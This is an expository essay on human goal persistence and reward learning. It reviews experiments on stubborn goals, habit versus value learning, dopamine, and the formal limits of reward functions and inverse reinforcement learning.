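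A fair standard for judging these choices has to count the loss from switching. One such model simulates many possible futures for the offers and picks the catch likely to fill the net soonest. It predicted the choices of 30 volunteers better than three simpler rules did, but the volunteers stayed with their catch longer than the model would have, especially when the net was nearly full. Temptation and frustration both influenced them less as the net filled, and the influence of temptation declined more.

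Holton and colleagues suspected people were paying less attention to the alternatives. In a separate session, the three sea creatures flashed up in random places for half a second before each choice, and the volunteers had to click where each had been. Their accuracy had no effect on the offers. They were faster and more accurate at locating the creature they were collecting, and their accuracy for it improved the longer they had pursued it. Those with the largest advantage for the current goal also tended to have stayed too long with a catch in the earlier session, with a correlation of 0.50.

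The earlier session took place in a brain scanner. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, rose with progress towards a full net, even between decisions. This pattern was stronger in people who persisted too long and in those who attended more to the current goal. In the ventral striatum, signals about the value of the alternatives faded as the net filled. They did not fade significantly in the anterior cingulate cortex, which other studies have linked to switching and exploring, so part of the brain may have kept tracking the alternatives after they stopped affecting choices.

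These are correlations in a small group, and they do not show whether attention makes people persist or persisting draws their attention. The evidence that the prefrontal region contributes to commitment comes from 23 patients with brain damage in various places. Only damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicted a weaker tendency to persist too long, but just five patients had this damage. They filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as healthy people of the same age. Their choices were no more random, so it is unlikely that they had just lost track of the task.

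The same patients might not do as well in ordinary life. Holton told Science News, in *This new year, maybe resolve to quit*, that people with this kind of damage can struggle to keep a job because they cannot give their future any structure. The region probably does more than keep a goal in place, since the review *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* also gives it a role in choosing goals.

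### Whether stubbornness is useful

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that persistence often serves a purpose, although most models of decision-making include it only as a nuisance term to improve the fit. They point out that people can become committed to a goal before they have invested anything in it. In one study they describe, adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later and learned the costs only after choosing. The participants still tended to keep their choice, which sunk costs cannot explain.

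*The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* (Lee, Keil and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the idea that choosing a goal affects whether people keep it. In its experiment, one group of students set themselves a target for how many letter *a*s they could circle in a passage in one minute. A second group was given the same targets, and a third took over targets from students who had already tried and failed to meet them. Students who had missed their target, or inherited a missed one, then decided how to divide two more minutes between the old target and a new one that they could set themselves. Those who had set the old target gave it 71 per cent of the time, those who had been given it 60 per cent, and those who had inherited it 51 per cent. Only the difference between 71 and 51 per cent was statistically clear. Because the students with inherited targets had neither chosen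 them nor worked on them, that difference does not separate the effect of choosing from the effect of effort.

According to Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, one benefit of commitment is saving thought. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can ignore most of what is in the shop. Replacing one plan with another also takes mental effort, and preliminary results in Molinaro's *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias* (2025) suggest that this effort contributes to persistence. The effort of switching can't fully explain persistence, because people will work hard to change how they reach a goal. A cook who finds that the shop has run out of lasagne sheets may drive across town for some without considering another dish.

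Commitment also protects a decision from passing temptations, such as buying a takeaway on the way home. A concrete goal can also stand in for values that are too abstract to guide each action. People play football to see their friends and get some exercise, but during the match they try to score, because "stay healthy" doesn't help them decide where to pass. But they may keep trying to score even when the game no longer benefits their health or friendships.

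These benefits are plausible, but the argument shows only that stubbornness can be beneficial. If people persist for these reasons, they should persist more when, for example, temptation is likely or there are many alternatives to consider. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly leave that question to future research.

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly's account also has to explain how people give up on a goal. Rubicon models, named after Julius Caesar's point of no return, hold that people stop comparing goals once they have chosen one and think only about how to achieve it. Taken literally, this would mean that people could not abandon a failed goal. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that people check their current goal against a threshold, such as the rate of progress they expected, instead of comparing it with every alternative. Animals looking for food do much the same when they leave a patch once its yield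 drops below the average for the area. Such a check would also explain why frustration continued to affect the volunteers with the fishing nets after temptation had lost most of its effect.

### Choosing goals by habit

A person can plan carefully how to reach a goal without having thought much about whether to pursue it. Cushman and Morris (2015) called this habitual goal selection, in which the choice of goal is model-free and its pursuit is model-based. According to Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, participants in a multi-step task tended to choose their goals by habit and then planned flexibly how to reach them.

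This division saves effort, because planning for one goal is much easier than planning for every possible goal and comparing the results. But stored values adapt slowly, so the person may not notice that a goal is no longer worth pursuing. For example, a woman who has enjoyed three spring marathons may enter a fourth out of habit. She then carefully plans her training around a new job, although a few minutes' planning before she entered would have been enough for her to see that she should skip the race this year. Only her choice of the marathon was habitual. Each of her training runs would pass a devaluation test, since she would drop any run that no longer helped her prepare.

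### Avoiding a harmless punishment

People may also keep acting on a goal after someone tells them to stop. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (Sharp, Russek and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 192 online participants repeatedly chose between two pictures. Either picture could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither, with chances that drifted over time. On some trials the goal was to seek reward, so a gold circle earned participants a point and a black one did nothing. On others the goal was to avoid punishment, so a black circle lost them a point and a gold one did nothing. The screen showed what each circle was worth while participants were choosing, so they did not need to remember the goal.

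The best strategy is to learn which circles each picture tends to produce and to consider only the circle that currently counts. Participants did this to some extent, but also tended to repeat choices that had earned points under an earlier goal. They often avoided pictures that produced black circles even when black circles were harmless. Their tendency to seek gold circles when gold circles were worthless was much weaker. When reward trials became more common, participants devoted more of their planning to reward, but made no similar adjustment for punishment.

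In simulations, an agent that fully followed the instructions scored about 40 per cent more than one that always sought gold and avoided black. An agent that always avoided black circles but was otherwise flexible fell less far behind. It avoided punishment as successfully as the fully flexible agent and missed only some of the reward. Sharp and colleagues therefore suggest that people may use this strategy to save effort, and that it may have evolved because overlooking a danger is usually worse than a false alarm.

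The journal's reviewers asked Sharp and colleagues whether people were using a strategy at all, or were just distracted while trying to follow the instructions. The best evidence against distraction is the difference between reward and punishment, since general distraction should affect both goals. But black circles could simply be harder to ignore, in which case people would avoid them without any strategy. The reviewers also questioned the exclusion of 56 people, most of whom had chosen as if they misunderstood the circles. When the researchers repeated the analysis with nearly everyone included, the difference between punishment and reward was larger.

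People who worried a lot seemed slightly more likely to keep avoiding harmless black circles. This link was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other symptoms and strategies, and it was no longer significant after a stricter correction for the number of tests.

### Poor goals and faulty learning in depression and anxiety

Migó and Treadway suggest that some people with depression or anxiety learn normally but fail to revise their goals. They apply this idea to rumination, in which someone goes over the same painful event again and again. For example, a man whose marriage has ended may want to be certain why. He may learn something useful the first few times he thinks about it, but he cannot become completely certain, and he will keep thinking about it as long as he wants to be. He may eventually conclude that effort is useless, and apply that conclusion to other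 goals as well. He can reach this conclusion only if he is learning normally, because he has to notice that his efforts keep failing.

Aiming to avoid losses can also reduce people's pleasure. Someone trying not to crunch enjoys a bag of crisps less than someone thinking about the taste. Similarly, a woman who spends the week trying not to embarrass herself will get less out of her conversations than if she were trying to get to know people. A laboratory test might find that she responds normally to wins and losses, because it does not measure what she aims for in the rest of her life.

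The evidence for this proposal is indirect. Studies of reward learning in depression and anxiety have had mixed results, with some finding basic learning intact. Migó and Treadway also argue from treatment. In behavioural activation, patients plan activities that give them pleasure or a sense of mastery and learn from the results, which requires the ability to learn from reward. Acceptance and commitment therapy helps patients choose activities that fit their long-term values over ones that merely relieve distress. But a treatment that improves someone's goals may help whether or not poor goals caused the illness. Patients could also learn well enough to benefit from therapy but less well than other people. Migó and Treadway accept that some patients have lower-level problems, and note that exposure therapy changes learned fear directly.

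Research on giving up goals both supports and complicates the proposal. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly cite a meta-analysis in which people who found it easier to let go of goals generally had better wellbeing. Among people at risk of depression, however, those who let go more easily had more symptoms. This fits the account of Migó and Treadway, who expect patients to cling to unreachable goals at first and then stop trying as hopelessness spreads. But if depression can involve both too much persistence and too little, a single measurement will rarely count against their theory, so researchers would have to follow the same people over time to test it.

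Migó and Treadway present no new data, and their predictions remain untested. They expect, for example, that people's answers about their goals before a task will help predict how they appear to learn from gains and losses, even after accounting for their diagnosis. They also expect that telling people to avoid losses, rather than to earn as much as possible, will affect the results of patients and healthy volunteers differently.

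A version of the suit game could test Migó and Treadway's central claim more directly. One suit would stop yielding tokens when it was nearly complete, and players would estimate their chance of getting a token before each round. People who fail to learn would keep giving high estimates. People with the problem Migó and Treadway describe would give accurate, low estimates but still choose the suit.

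### How the four positions fare

The hardest result to explain is that people become more reluctant to drop a goal as they get closer to it, even more than the odds justify. The first position can explain this by assuming that people have learned to value being nearly finished, because reward has usually followed soon after. A simple reward learner failed to reproduce the results of the suit game, but it had no information about how full each suit was, so its failure is weak evidence against this explanation.

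The second position needs a bigger change. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, cites the psychologist Kurt Lewin's suggestion that committing to a goal turns it into a "quasi-need", which creates tension until the person reaches the goal. A modular agent could then have a temporary module for each goal. This would explain why people persist, but not why they persist more as they get closer. In the drive formula used earlier, removing the last unit of a deficit brings the least reward, so the goal should become less attractive towards the end.

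Randall O'Reilly's version of the third position fits best. In this version, once a person is pursuing a goal, progress becomes rewarding and other needs become less noticeable, which is close to what happened with the fishing nets. The simplest version, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, does not predict any excess. Both versions can explain commitment before any investment, as long as choosing a goal is enough to make it rewarding.

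The fourth position has to explain why people stay with a goal, but the criteria proposed for it favour leaving. A player with six cats has made progress towards a suit but is not getting any better at collecting cats, so learning progress gives no reason to stay. When the odds fall, collecting cats yields less than expected, and a learner guided by expected prediction error should leave. The fourth position therefore needs an added penalty for reconsidering goals, or an upper learner that chooses by habit. Gershman does accept that a two-level agent may keep a poor goal for too long.

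The third position has trouble explaining why people avoid harmless black circles, because a circle should stop being punishing as soon as the goal changes. Its supporters would have to assume that old goals fade slowly, and that goals about threats fade more slowly than others. The second position can explain the result more easily, because it has separate modules for gains and losses and an arbitration rule that cannot fully suppress the loss module. Innate danger circuits can explain the result under the first position, if losing a point in an online game is enough to trigger them.

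Migó and Treadway's proposal fits the fourth position, since it requires the choice of goals to go wrong while learning from outcomes stays normal. If their predictions hold up, they will be some of the better evidence that people have two levels of learning. Habitual goal selection also fits two levels, with stored values at the upper level and planning at the lower.

In all these experiments, people who dropped one goal still wanted what it was for. A player who switches from cats to hats still wants points, much as a runner who switches from the marathon to the half marathon after a knee injury still wants to race. It would be a different kind of change if, two years later, she no longer cared about running and did not miss it. The suit game probably could not show that kind of change, because it lasted about half an hour and players had no earlier attachment to the cartoon cats.

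## Whether human reward learning uses reinforcement learning at all

Even the momentum model of the suit game updates its values with a prediction error. So do most other models of goals, because psychologists have long assumed that people learn from reward by correcting stored values a little at a time. Two large analyses of human choices, published since late 2025, suggest that people may hardly learn this way in common laboratory tasks.

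### Mistakes that people repeat

Someone learning which key goes with which picture may seem to be learning values when they are only remembering the last answer. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, separated the two by varying how many pictures people had to learn at once. Each block had between two and six pictures, shown in mixed order 10 to 15 times each, and volunteers learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each picture. Working memory can easily hold the answers for two pictures, but not for six. A slow value learner has no such limit, so its contribution should be clearest in the largest sets.

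Collins analysed seven datasets in which 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia, learned which key to press for each picture in a set. They learned small sets almost at once and large sets gradually. The gradual learning looks like value learning, but people's mistakes in large sets do not fit that account. Each picture had two wrong keys, and anyone who learns from errors should avoid the one they have already tried. People did this in sets of two or three pictures. But in four of the five datasets that included sets of six, their mistakes in those sets no longer depended on which wrong key they had pressed before. In two datasets, people late in learning a large set even tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often.

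A value learner should avoid repeating mistakes, because each one lowers the value of the key pressed. With a learning rate of 0.1, one wrong press would lower it from 0.33 to 0.30. Collins also tried models in which the slow learner ignored errors. These failed too, because working memory still helped the simulated volunteers avoid some mistakes, even in large sets. The models could match the data only if the slow process made people more likely to repeat their mistakes.

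The best-fitting model therefore replaced the value learner with a habit process:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

H is the strength of the link between a picture and a key, and α is the learning rate. Every press strengthens the link, so pressing a wrong key raises H for that key from 0.33 to 0.40. In the fitted model, a wrong press could strengthen the link less than a right one, but never weakened it. In large sets, habit makes people repeat old mistakes about as strongly as memory helps them avoid those mistakes.

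This model also fitted best when feedback was unreliable, with the correct key bringing good feedback only 92 or 77 per cent of the time. That result matters because value learners are good at averaging over unreliable outcomes, but it comes from only 34 people. Collins could not exclude a model combining working memory, habit and value learning, which fitted worse but could also reproduce the pattern of mistakes.

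### How habit can look like value learning

A habit process cannot learn from reward on its own. In Collins's simulation of a choice between two options, it performed at chance. It becomes useful when working memory influences the choices it strengthens.

Suppose one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. A player remembers only the last result from each machine and chooses the one that paid last time, or picks at random if both results were the same. In the long run, this player will choose the better machine 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the habit of choosing each machine starts at a strength of 0.5 and grows with each choice at a learning rate of 0.1. After 20 choices, 16 of them for the better machine, the habit of choosing that machine has a strength of 1 − 0.5 × 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.91. The habit for the other machine, chosen four times, has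 a strength of about 0.67.

A value learner that started at 0.5 and made the same 20 choices would, on average, value the machines at about 0.74 and 0.40. Both learners now prefer the better machine, although the habit process ignored the payouts. A researcher who saw only the choices could easily conclude that the player had learned the machines' values. Many standard experiments offer only two options, so they cannot show whether people repeat one particular mistake more than another.

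### Neural networks inside a standard model

Researchers can only compare the models they think of, and a better value learner might exist that nobody has written down. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, tested many such models at once. They replaced the equations of a standard value learner with neural networks, which can learn almost any rule from data, and then gave the networks more information in steps. If an addition improves the predictions, the simpler model was missing something that people use.

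Their data came from 862 people who made 617,871 choices. On each trial, a person chose one of four options and received between 1 and 100 points, and the points available from each option drifted over time. The researchers fitted the models to data from 80 per cent of the people and tested them on data from others. Random guessing would predict 25 per cent of the choices correctly.

| Model | What determines the new value of the chosen option | Choices predicted |
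|---|---|---|
| Best standard value learner | Its old value and the latest reward, combined by a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| Flexible value learner | The same information, combined by any rule | 60.8% |
| Learner with context | The same, plus the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Learner with memory | The latest reward and a detailed memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | No fixed structure | 68.3% |

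Each of the first four models also has a separate part for the tendency to repeat or switch actions, and the researchers made that part more flexible in the same way.

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant. When the researchers let a network find the best rule for updating a value, it found one very close to the standard formula. This result means that no model can fully account for the data if it stores one running value per option and updates it using only that value and the latest reward, whatever formula it uses.

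This finding does not rule out every kind of gradual learning. In the model with memory, the network converted each reward into a value without using the option's old value, so it calculated no prediction error. But the memory itself built up gradually. Some parts of it tracked the last few rewards and others tracked the whole history, and it mainly changed how strongly people responded to differences in reward. People seem to have kept a gradually changing impression of the whole game, which affected how they treated the latest result.

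Eckstein and colleagues also found that people were more likely to stay with an option whose rewards had just risen, whereas the standard model predicts the opposite. Suppose one player receives 40 points and then 60 from the same option, while another receives 80 and then 60. The running average is higher for the second player, so the model predicts that the second player is more likely to choose the option again.

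One weakness is that the researchers fitted a single model to everybody. A network with a long memory can adapt its predictions to the type of player, so part of its advantage may come from differences between people rather than from how each person learns. Further analyses made it unlikely that this explains the main result, but it may have contributed.

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used the same data but had a language model repeatedly rewrite short programs. They kept the programs that predicted choices well, then simplified them. In the resulting programs for people, the latest reward replaced the old value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drifted towards the recent average reward. This implies that only the latest reward from an option encourages people to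 choose it again, while earlier rewards encourage them to switch by making the alternatives look better. The researchers found this pattern in the data.

These results support Collins on the importance of memory but not on habit. In two of the programs, choosing something else once erased the tendency to repeat an action, whereas Collins's habits build slowly and do not fade. The tasks may explain the difference, since Collins's habits link a key to a particular picture, while the four-option game always presents the same situation. Both lines of research find that the standard model fails, but they agree less on what should replace it.

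### Planners with the wrong idea of the game

The two-step task is a separate source of evidence for value learning. Most people's choices in it mix model-free and model-based patterns, which researchers usually take as a sign of two systems. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* describes growing support for the view that these systems interact while people learn, as well as when they choose.

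Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, suggested that the mixture could come from people who only plan but misunderstand the game. They simulated a planner that learned much more from a first choice's usual result (learning rate 0.8) than from its unusual result (0.2). A planner that understands the game tends to repeat its choice when treasure follows a usual flight and to switch when treasure follows an unusual one, and these tendencies cancel out on average. In the mistaken planner the first tendency is stronger, so treasure makes it repeat its choice on average. The standard analysis treats that effect as the mark of model-free learning, and it wrongly classed this planner as a mixture. It also misclassified as a mixture a planner that believed one of the first choices was unlucky and halved the value of whatever followed.

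Feher da Silva and Hare came to this idea by accident while studying habits. They got results that neither kind of learning could explain and suspected that their volunteers were confused, so they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for the unusual results. On a scale where 1 means pure planning, the typical volunteer scored 0.76 in one story version and 0.79 in another, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a later one with 206 people. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they argue that many participants in such experiments misunderstand the task in important ways.

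Behavior that seems to come from two interacting systems could come from a single planner correcting its model of the task. A patient who seems too reliant on habit may instead have understood the instructions less well than other people did.

The claim that well-instructed people only plan is less secure. The story versions had just 45 volunteers in total. In a larger replication, 59 students who read the same kind of story still showed a mixture, and excluding those who failed questions about the rules made little difference.

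Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, tested people without first explaining how the task worked. At first, participants tended to repeat choices that had led to reward. After three sessions of 300 trials each, only 10 of 67 healthy volunteers showed clear signs of planning. Planning increased sharply once the researchers explained the structure. Models of planners with mistaken beliefs fitted the sessions before the explanation worse than the standard models did. These results suggest that people do not always plan, but they do not show that participants were learning values, because someone who repeats a choice that was just rewarded may only be remembering the last trial.

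The task can also mislead in the other direction, by making model-free strategies look like planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed this in simulations of some versions of the task in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, people with a larger working memory tended to score as more model-based (correlation 0.41), so the score may partly measure memory. These problems also weaken the case that people choose goals by habit and then plan how to reach them, since the evidence for it comes from a similar task with several steps.

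### What dopamine can and cannot defend

The strongest defence of value learning comes from neuroscience. The firing of dopamine cells closely matches the prediction-error equation, and rats learn about a redundant cue when researchers artificially produce the error signal. Collins also cites a 2012 experiment by Tai and colleagues, in which briefly stimulating particular cells in the striatum had the same effect on choices as changing an action's value. People are unlikely to have these circuits and not use them.

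However, some dopamine signals would fit a habit process as well as they fit reinforcement learning. The action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum resemble the term 1 − H in Collins's rule, which is large for an unfamiliar action and shrinks with repetition. Collins thinks the striatum may learn values that have little influence on behaviour in many human experiments.

Drug experiments can test dopamine's role in people more directly. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (2025), Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues gave 100 healthy adults a version of the picture task with two to five pictures. Each person took a placebo in one session, methylphenidate in another and sulpiride in a third. Methylphenidate keeps dopamine active for longer, and sulpiride blocks one type of dopamine receptor. The researchers also used brain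 scans to measure how quickly each person's striatum produced dopamine.

People who produced dopamine faster relied more on working memory, and sulpiride made people rely on it less. Methylphenidate improved accuracy, and people taking it gained more from each correct answer. In the fitted model, methylphenidate raised the rate of slow learning in people who produced dopamine quickly, but this effect was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. So dopamine appears to affect both fast and slow learning, and a drug that improves learning may do so by improving memory.

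The slow learning may still be habit. Westbrook and colleagues' model included working memory and a value learner but no habit process. Each correct answer also repeats the right keypress, so a drug that strengthened habits faster would produce much the same improvement. The value learner's contribution was also small. Westbrook told Dolan (2025), in *Dopamine's role in learning may be broader than previously thought*, that its learning rates were "tiny" once the model accounted for working memory.

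A surprise test at the end of each session offers better support for value learning. Correct answers had earned one or two points, with some pictures earning more than others. In the test, people saw pairs of pictures from different blocks and had to pick the one that had earned more. They did better than chance, especially when the difference was large. Working memory could not have held this information for so long, and a habit process would not have recorded it. Episodic memory, the memory of particular events, might have helped. But Collins accepts that such delayed tests fit the standard account, in which people gradually learn values.

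These results also affect the claim that some people with depression or anxiety learn normally but choose poor goals. Westbrook and colleagues warn that many studies reporting faulty reinforcement learning in patients may have found problems with working memory instead. Similarly, evidence that a patient's reinforcement learning is intact may only show that their working memory is intact.

### Short experiments and goals that take years

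These experiments favour working memory because feedback comes immediately, the same picture returns within seconds or minutes, and every block starts afresh. Somebody who has been running for two years cannot hold all those runs in working memory, so they must store anything they have learned from them in some other way.

A learning rate that is negligible in the laboratory could matter a great deal over years of repetition. With a rate of 0.01, a value learner closes only about 13 per cent of the gap between its first estimate and the true value after 14 trials, but more than 99 per cent after 500. A person who runs four times a week will reach 500 runs in less than two and a half years. A slow habit process would build up in the same way, so this calculation does not show which of the two people use.

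In the picture task and the four-option game, each choice brings its result at once and has no further consequences. These experiments therefore test whether people compare a reward with a stored value, but not whether value spreads backwards from an outcome to the steps that lead to it. Explanations of long-term goals rely heavily on this second process. In Byrnes's theory, for example, it makes the thought of phoning the bakery attractive.

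Miranda (2019) gives some idea of what longer experiments might show. Over many sessions, two rhesus monkeys completed far more trials of a two-stage task than people usually do, and their choices continued to show both model-free and model-based influences. But monkeys cannot read instructions, and we can learn little from two of them about how people come to care about running.

### Which explanations of goals survive

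If value learning is only a minor part of human learning, the third position is weakened least. A goal can determine what counts as success whether a person then updates a value or simply remembers which key worked, and a new goal would start out in working memory either way. When volunteers aimed for "+0" instead of "+1", the best-fitting model already combined working memory with habit. The position also claims that reaching a goal sends a reward signal to older brain circuits, which learn from it as they learn from food. This claim is doubtful because brain imaging suggests that the signal exists, but not that people need it to learn the task.

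Most of the fourth position still holds too, because people can judge their learning progress by remembering recent results. A student with a potion to make, for example, can remember which recipes have failed. Gershman's rule is weakened more, although people can still notice that a goal is going better than expected without storing values as the equations describe. The rule was attractive partly because the upper learner could reuse errors that the lower learner had already calculated, and this advantage disappears if the lower learner calculates none.

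The second position depends most on value learning, because its modules exist to learn separate values. The methods for combining those values correctly are mostly changes to the learning equations. The new results make it riskier to assume that a person's needs for company and rest each have a set of learned values. They do not refute the position, since its best evidence comes from animals, such as the rats that approached the salt lever as soon as they needed salt.

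The first position is harder to judge because none of the main human experiments used food, pain or affection. Volunteers learned from points or from being told they were correct, and innate rewards may train people differently. If innate rewards worked no differently, that would undermine shard theory, which requires reward, not just repetition, to determine which behaviour grows stronger. If repetition alone strengthened behaviour, the infant's random twitching would become habitual along with her reach for the juice, unless she remembered that reaching had worked and so did it more often. Byrnes's theory depends less on slow learning, because one bite of cake can change how appealing the whole idea of eating it is. It still requires the brain to correct its predictions and store the result for years.

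Collins's model also suggests a different explanation for why people keep choosing the same goal. In the usual account, a woman enters a fourth spring marathon out of habit because she enjoyed the first three. If habits ignore outcomes, three miserable marathons would strengthen the habit of entering nearly as much as three enjoyable ones. Remembering how miserable they were would normally stop her, so the habit should have the most influence when she fills in the form without thinking about last year's race.

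## What a reward function cannot explain about a goal

Even if the doubts about value learning proved unfounded, a researcher might write down a reward function that fitted everything the marathon runner did and still not understand her goal. Some goals have no reward function of the usual kind, and where one exists, many others may fit the same behaviour. A reward function may also predict what she does without showing why she thinks it is worth doing. People often confuse these limits, but they have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

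### A goal with no matching reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation and action. They imagined a designer who divides an agent's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then looks for a reward that gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. They proved that in some cases no such reward exists.

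Their main example has two states with two actions in each. A runner would face the same problem if her route passed two junctions, each with a choice between a hilly road and a flat one, and she wanted exactly one hill per run but did not mind which. Let the rewards at the first junction be a for the hill and b for the flat road, and at the second junction c for the hill and d for the flat road.

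| Route | Total reward | Acceptable to her |
|---|---|---|
| Hill, then flat | a + d | Yes |
| Flat, then hill | b + c | Yes |
| Hill, then hill | a + c | No |
| Flat, then flat | b + d | No |

The combined reward of the two acceptable routes is a + b + c + d, and so is that of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable routes therefore can't both have higher totals than the unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. For example, if she sets a and d to 1 and the others to 0, the first route has the highest total, 2, but the second, which she likes just as much, has the lowest, 0. Discounting does not help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor.

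Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed a lot from one another. They also proved that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This matters for human goals because people pursue the same goal in different environments.

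### When a reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when a Markov reward can represent a goal. They treat a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles on those histories. A matching reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

Four of these come from the standard theory of rational choice. Given any two prospects, the agent must prefer one or find them equally good, and its preferences must not form a cycle. Mixing both prospects with the same chance of a third must not change its preference between them. And if it prefers gold to silver and silver to bronze, it must find some gamble between gold and bronze exactly as good as silver.

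The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. If the same experience t comes before two different histories, it may shrink the difference in value between them but must not reverse it. In symbols, the utility u of t followed by a history h is

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for t and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which may differ from one experience to another. The runner who wants one hill breaks this condition. After a hill she prefers the flat road, and after a flat road she prefers the hill. Whichever she would prefer at the second junction taken by itself, one of the two beginnings has to reverse that preference, and multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 cannot do that.

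People may break the other conditions too. Suppose a runner wants to train as hard as she can while keeping her risk of injury below 5 per cent. A hard plan carries a risk of 8 per cent and an easy one 4 per cent, so she picks the easy plan. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the organisers will cancel the race before training starts, in which case she will rest. The hard plan's overall risk falls to 4 per cent, so she switches to it, even though each plan is as risky as before if she does train. Bowling and colleagues use a similar abstract example to show that goals with such a limit can violate the standard conditions.

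According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward also cannot represent a goal if some outcomes are impossible to compare or to measure on one scale. Someone torn between becoming a cellist and becoming a doctor may not rank either life above the other. This is different from finding them equally good, because then a slightly higher salary for doctors would settle the matter, and it often doesn't.

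Bowling and colleagues do not think that evidence of human irrationality refutes the reward hypothesis, because people can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. This is fair, but it leaves open whether people's goals are coherent.

### What memory restores

Modellers can solve the problem of the two junctions by including the runner's first choice of road in her state at the second junction. She can then receive a reward of 1 for a hill after a flat road or a flat road after a hill, and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues mention later work showing that a simple way of constructing states solves this type of problem.

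More generally, if reward can depend on the whole history, the four standard conditions are enough. The reward for each new experience is then how much it changes the utility of everything so far. This can take a lot of memory, since 20 junctions with two roads each produce more than a million possible histories. But a runner who only wants a certain number of hills needs to remember only the count so far, which has 21 possible values. The reward-producing programs that described people's invented games similarly tracked only the parts of the record that affected the score.

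Another solution is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there are several Markov rewards that together pick it out. The runner could have one reward that counts hills and another that counts flat roads, and require at least 1 from each. Only the two routes she wants would qualify. Whether this favours the second position, with its separate modules, depends on the arbitration rule. If she added the two rewards together, all four routes would score 2.

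The theorems are therefore a weak objection to reinforcement learning models of people, who have memories. But memory doesn't help when a person cannot compare some outcomes or wants to limit overall risk, as in the injury example, because those goals violate the standard conditions.

### Combining goals and combining behaviours

People can also combine two goals and act sensibly on the result. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat. When it wants a big cheese and a small blue one, its best path bends to one side to collect the blue cheese on the way. When it wants the big cheese and a small pink one, its best path bends to the other side. Averaging the two paths may make the rat go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. The rat collects all three if it combines its goals before planning.

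Similarly, someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury increases their training distance gradually, rather than alternating between hard training and staying on the sofa. Neither goal alone would produce this plan. A model of the mind as several learners therefore has to explain where the goals are combined. Learners that only recommend actions may never propose the best compromise, and adding up learners' values can also go wrong, as the choice between two juices showed.

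The way a person states a goal can also matter. Suppose a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours sets an intermediate goal of beating the previous day's time. If she rewards herself for every minute gained and ignores minutes lost, she can alternate forever between running five kilometres in 27 minutes and in 25, earning a reward of 2 every second day. She needs an equal penalty for every minute lost, so that the gains and losses cancel. Abel and Ho cite a classic result that intermediate rewards must have this kind of form to guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same.

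With the penalty in place, her two reward functions contain different numbers but favour the same behaviour. Abel and Ho conclude that the numbers in a reward function have meaning only through the preferences they produce. Because different reward functions can favour the same behaviour, it is harder to infer the reward from the behaviour.

### Any reward can fit any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out that behaviour depends on two unknowns, the reward function and what they call the planner. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes.

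Suppose a woman runs every morning. She may enjoy running and be good at getting what she enjoys. She may care about nothing and have a planner that makes her run regardless. Her reward function may give her 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else. Or she may hate running and have a planner that always picks the worst option. All of these explanations can make the same predictions in every situation, so watching her longer would not show which one is right.

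Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward function, and they argue that preferring the simplest pair does not solve the problem. A few extra lines of code can turn a believable pair into an absurd one by working out what the woman would do and rewarding exactly that. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

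A believable pair also has to specify which behaviours are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that details like these make a believable pair longer than the absurd ones. They conclude that anyone inferring what a person wants has to start with assumptions about what people value or what counts as reasonable, which observation alone cannot supply.

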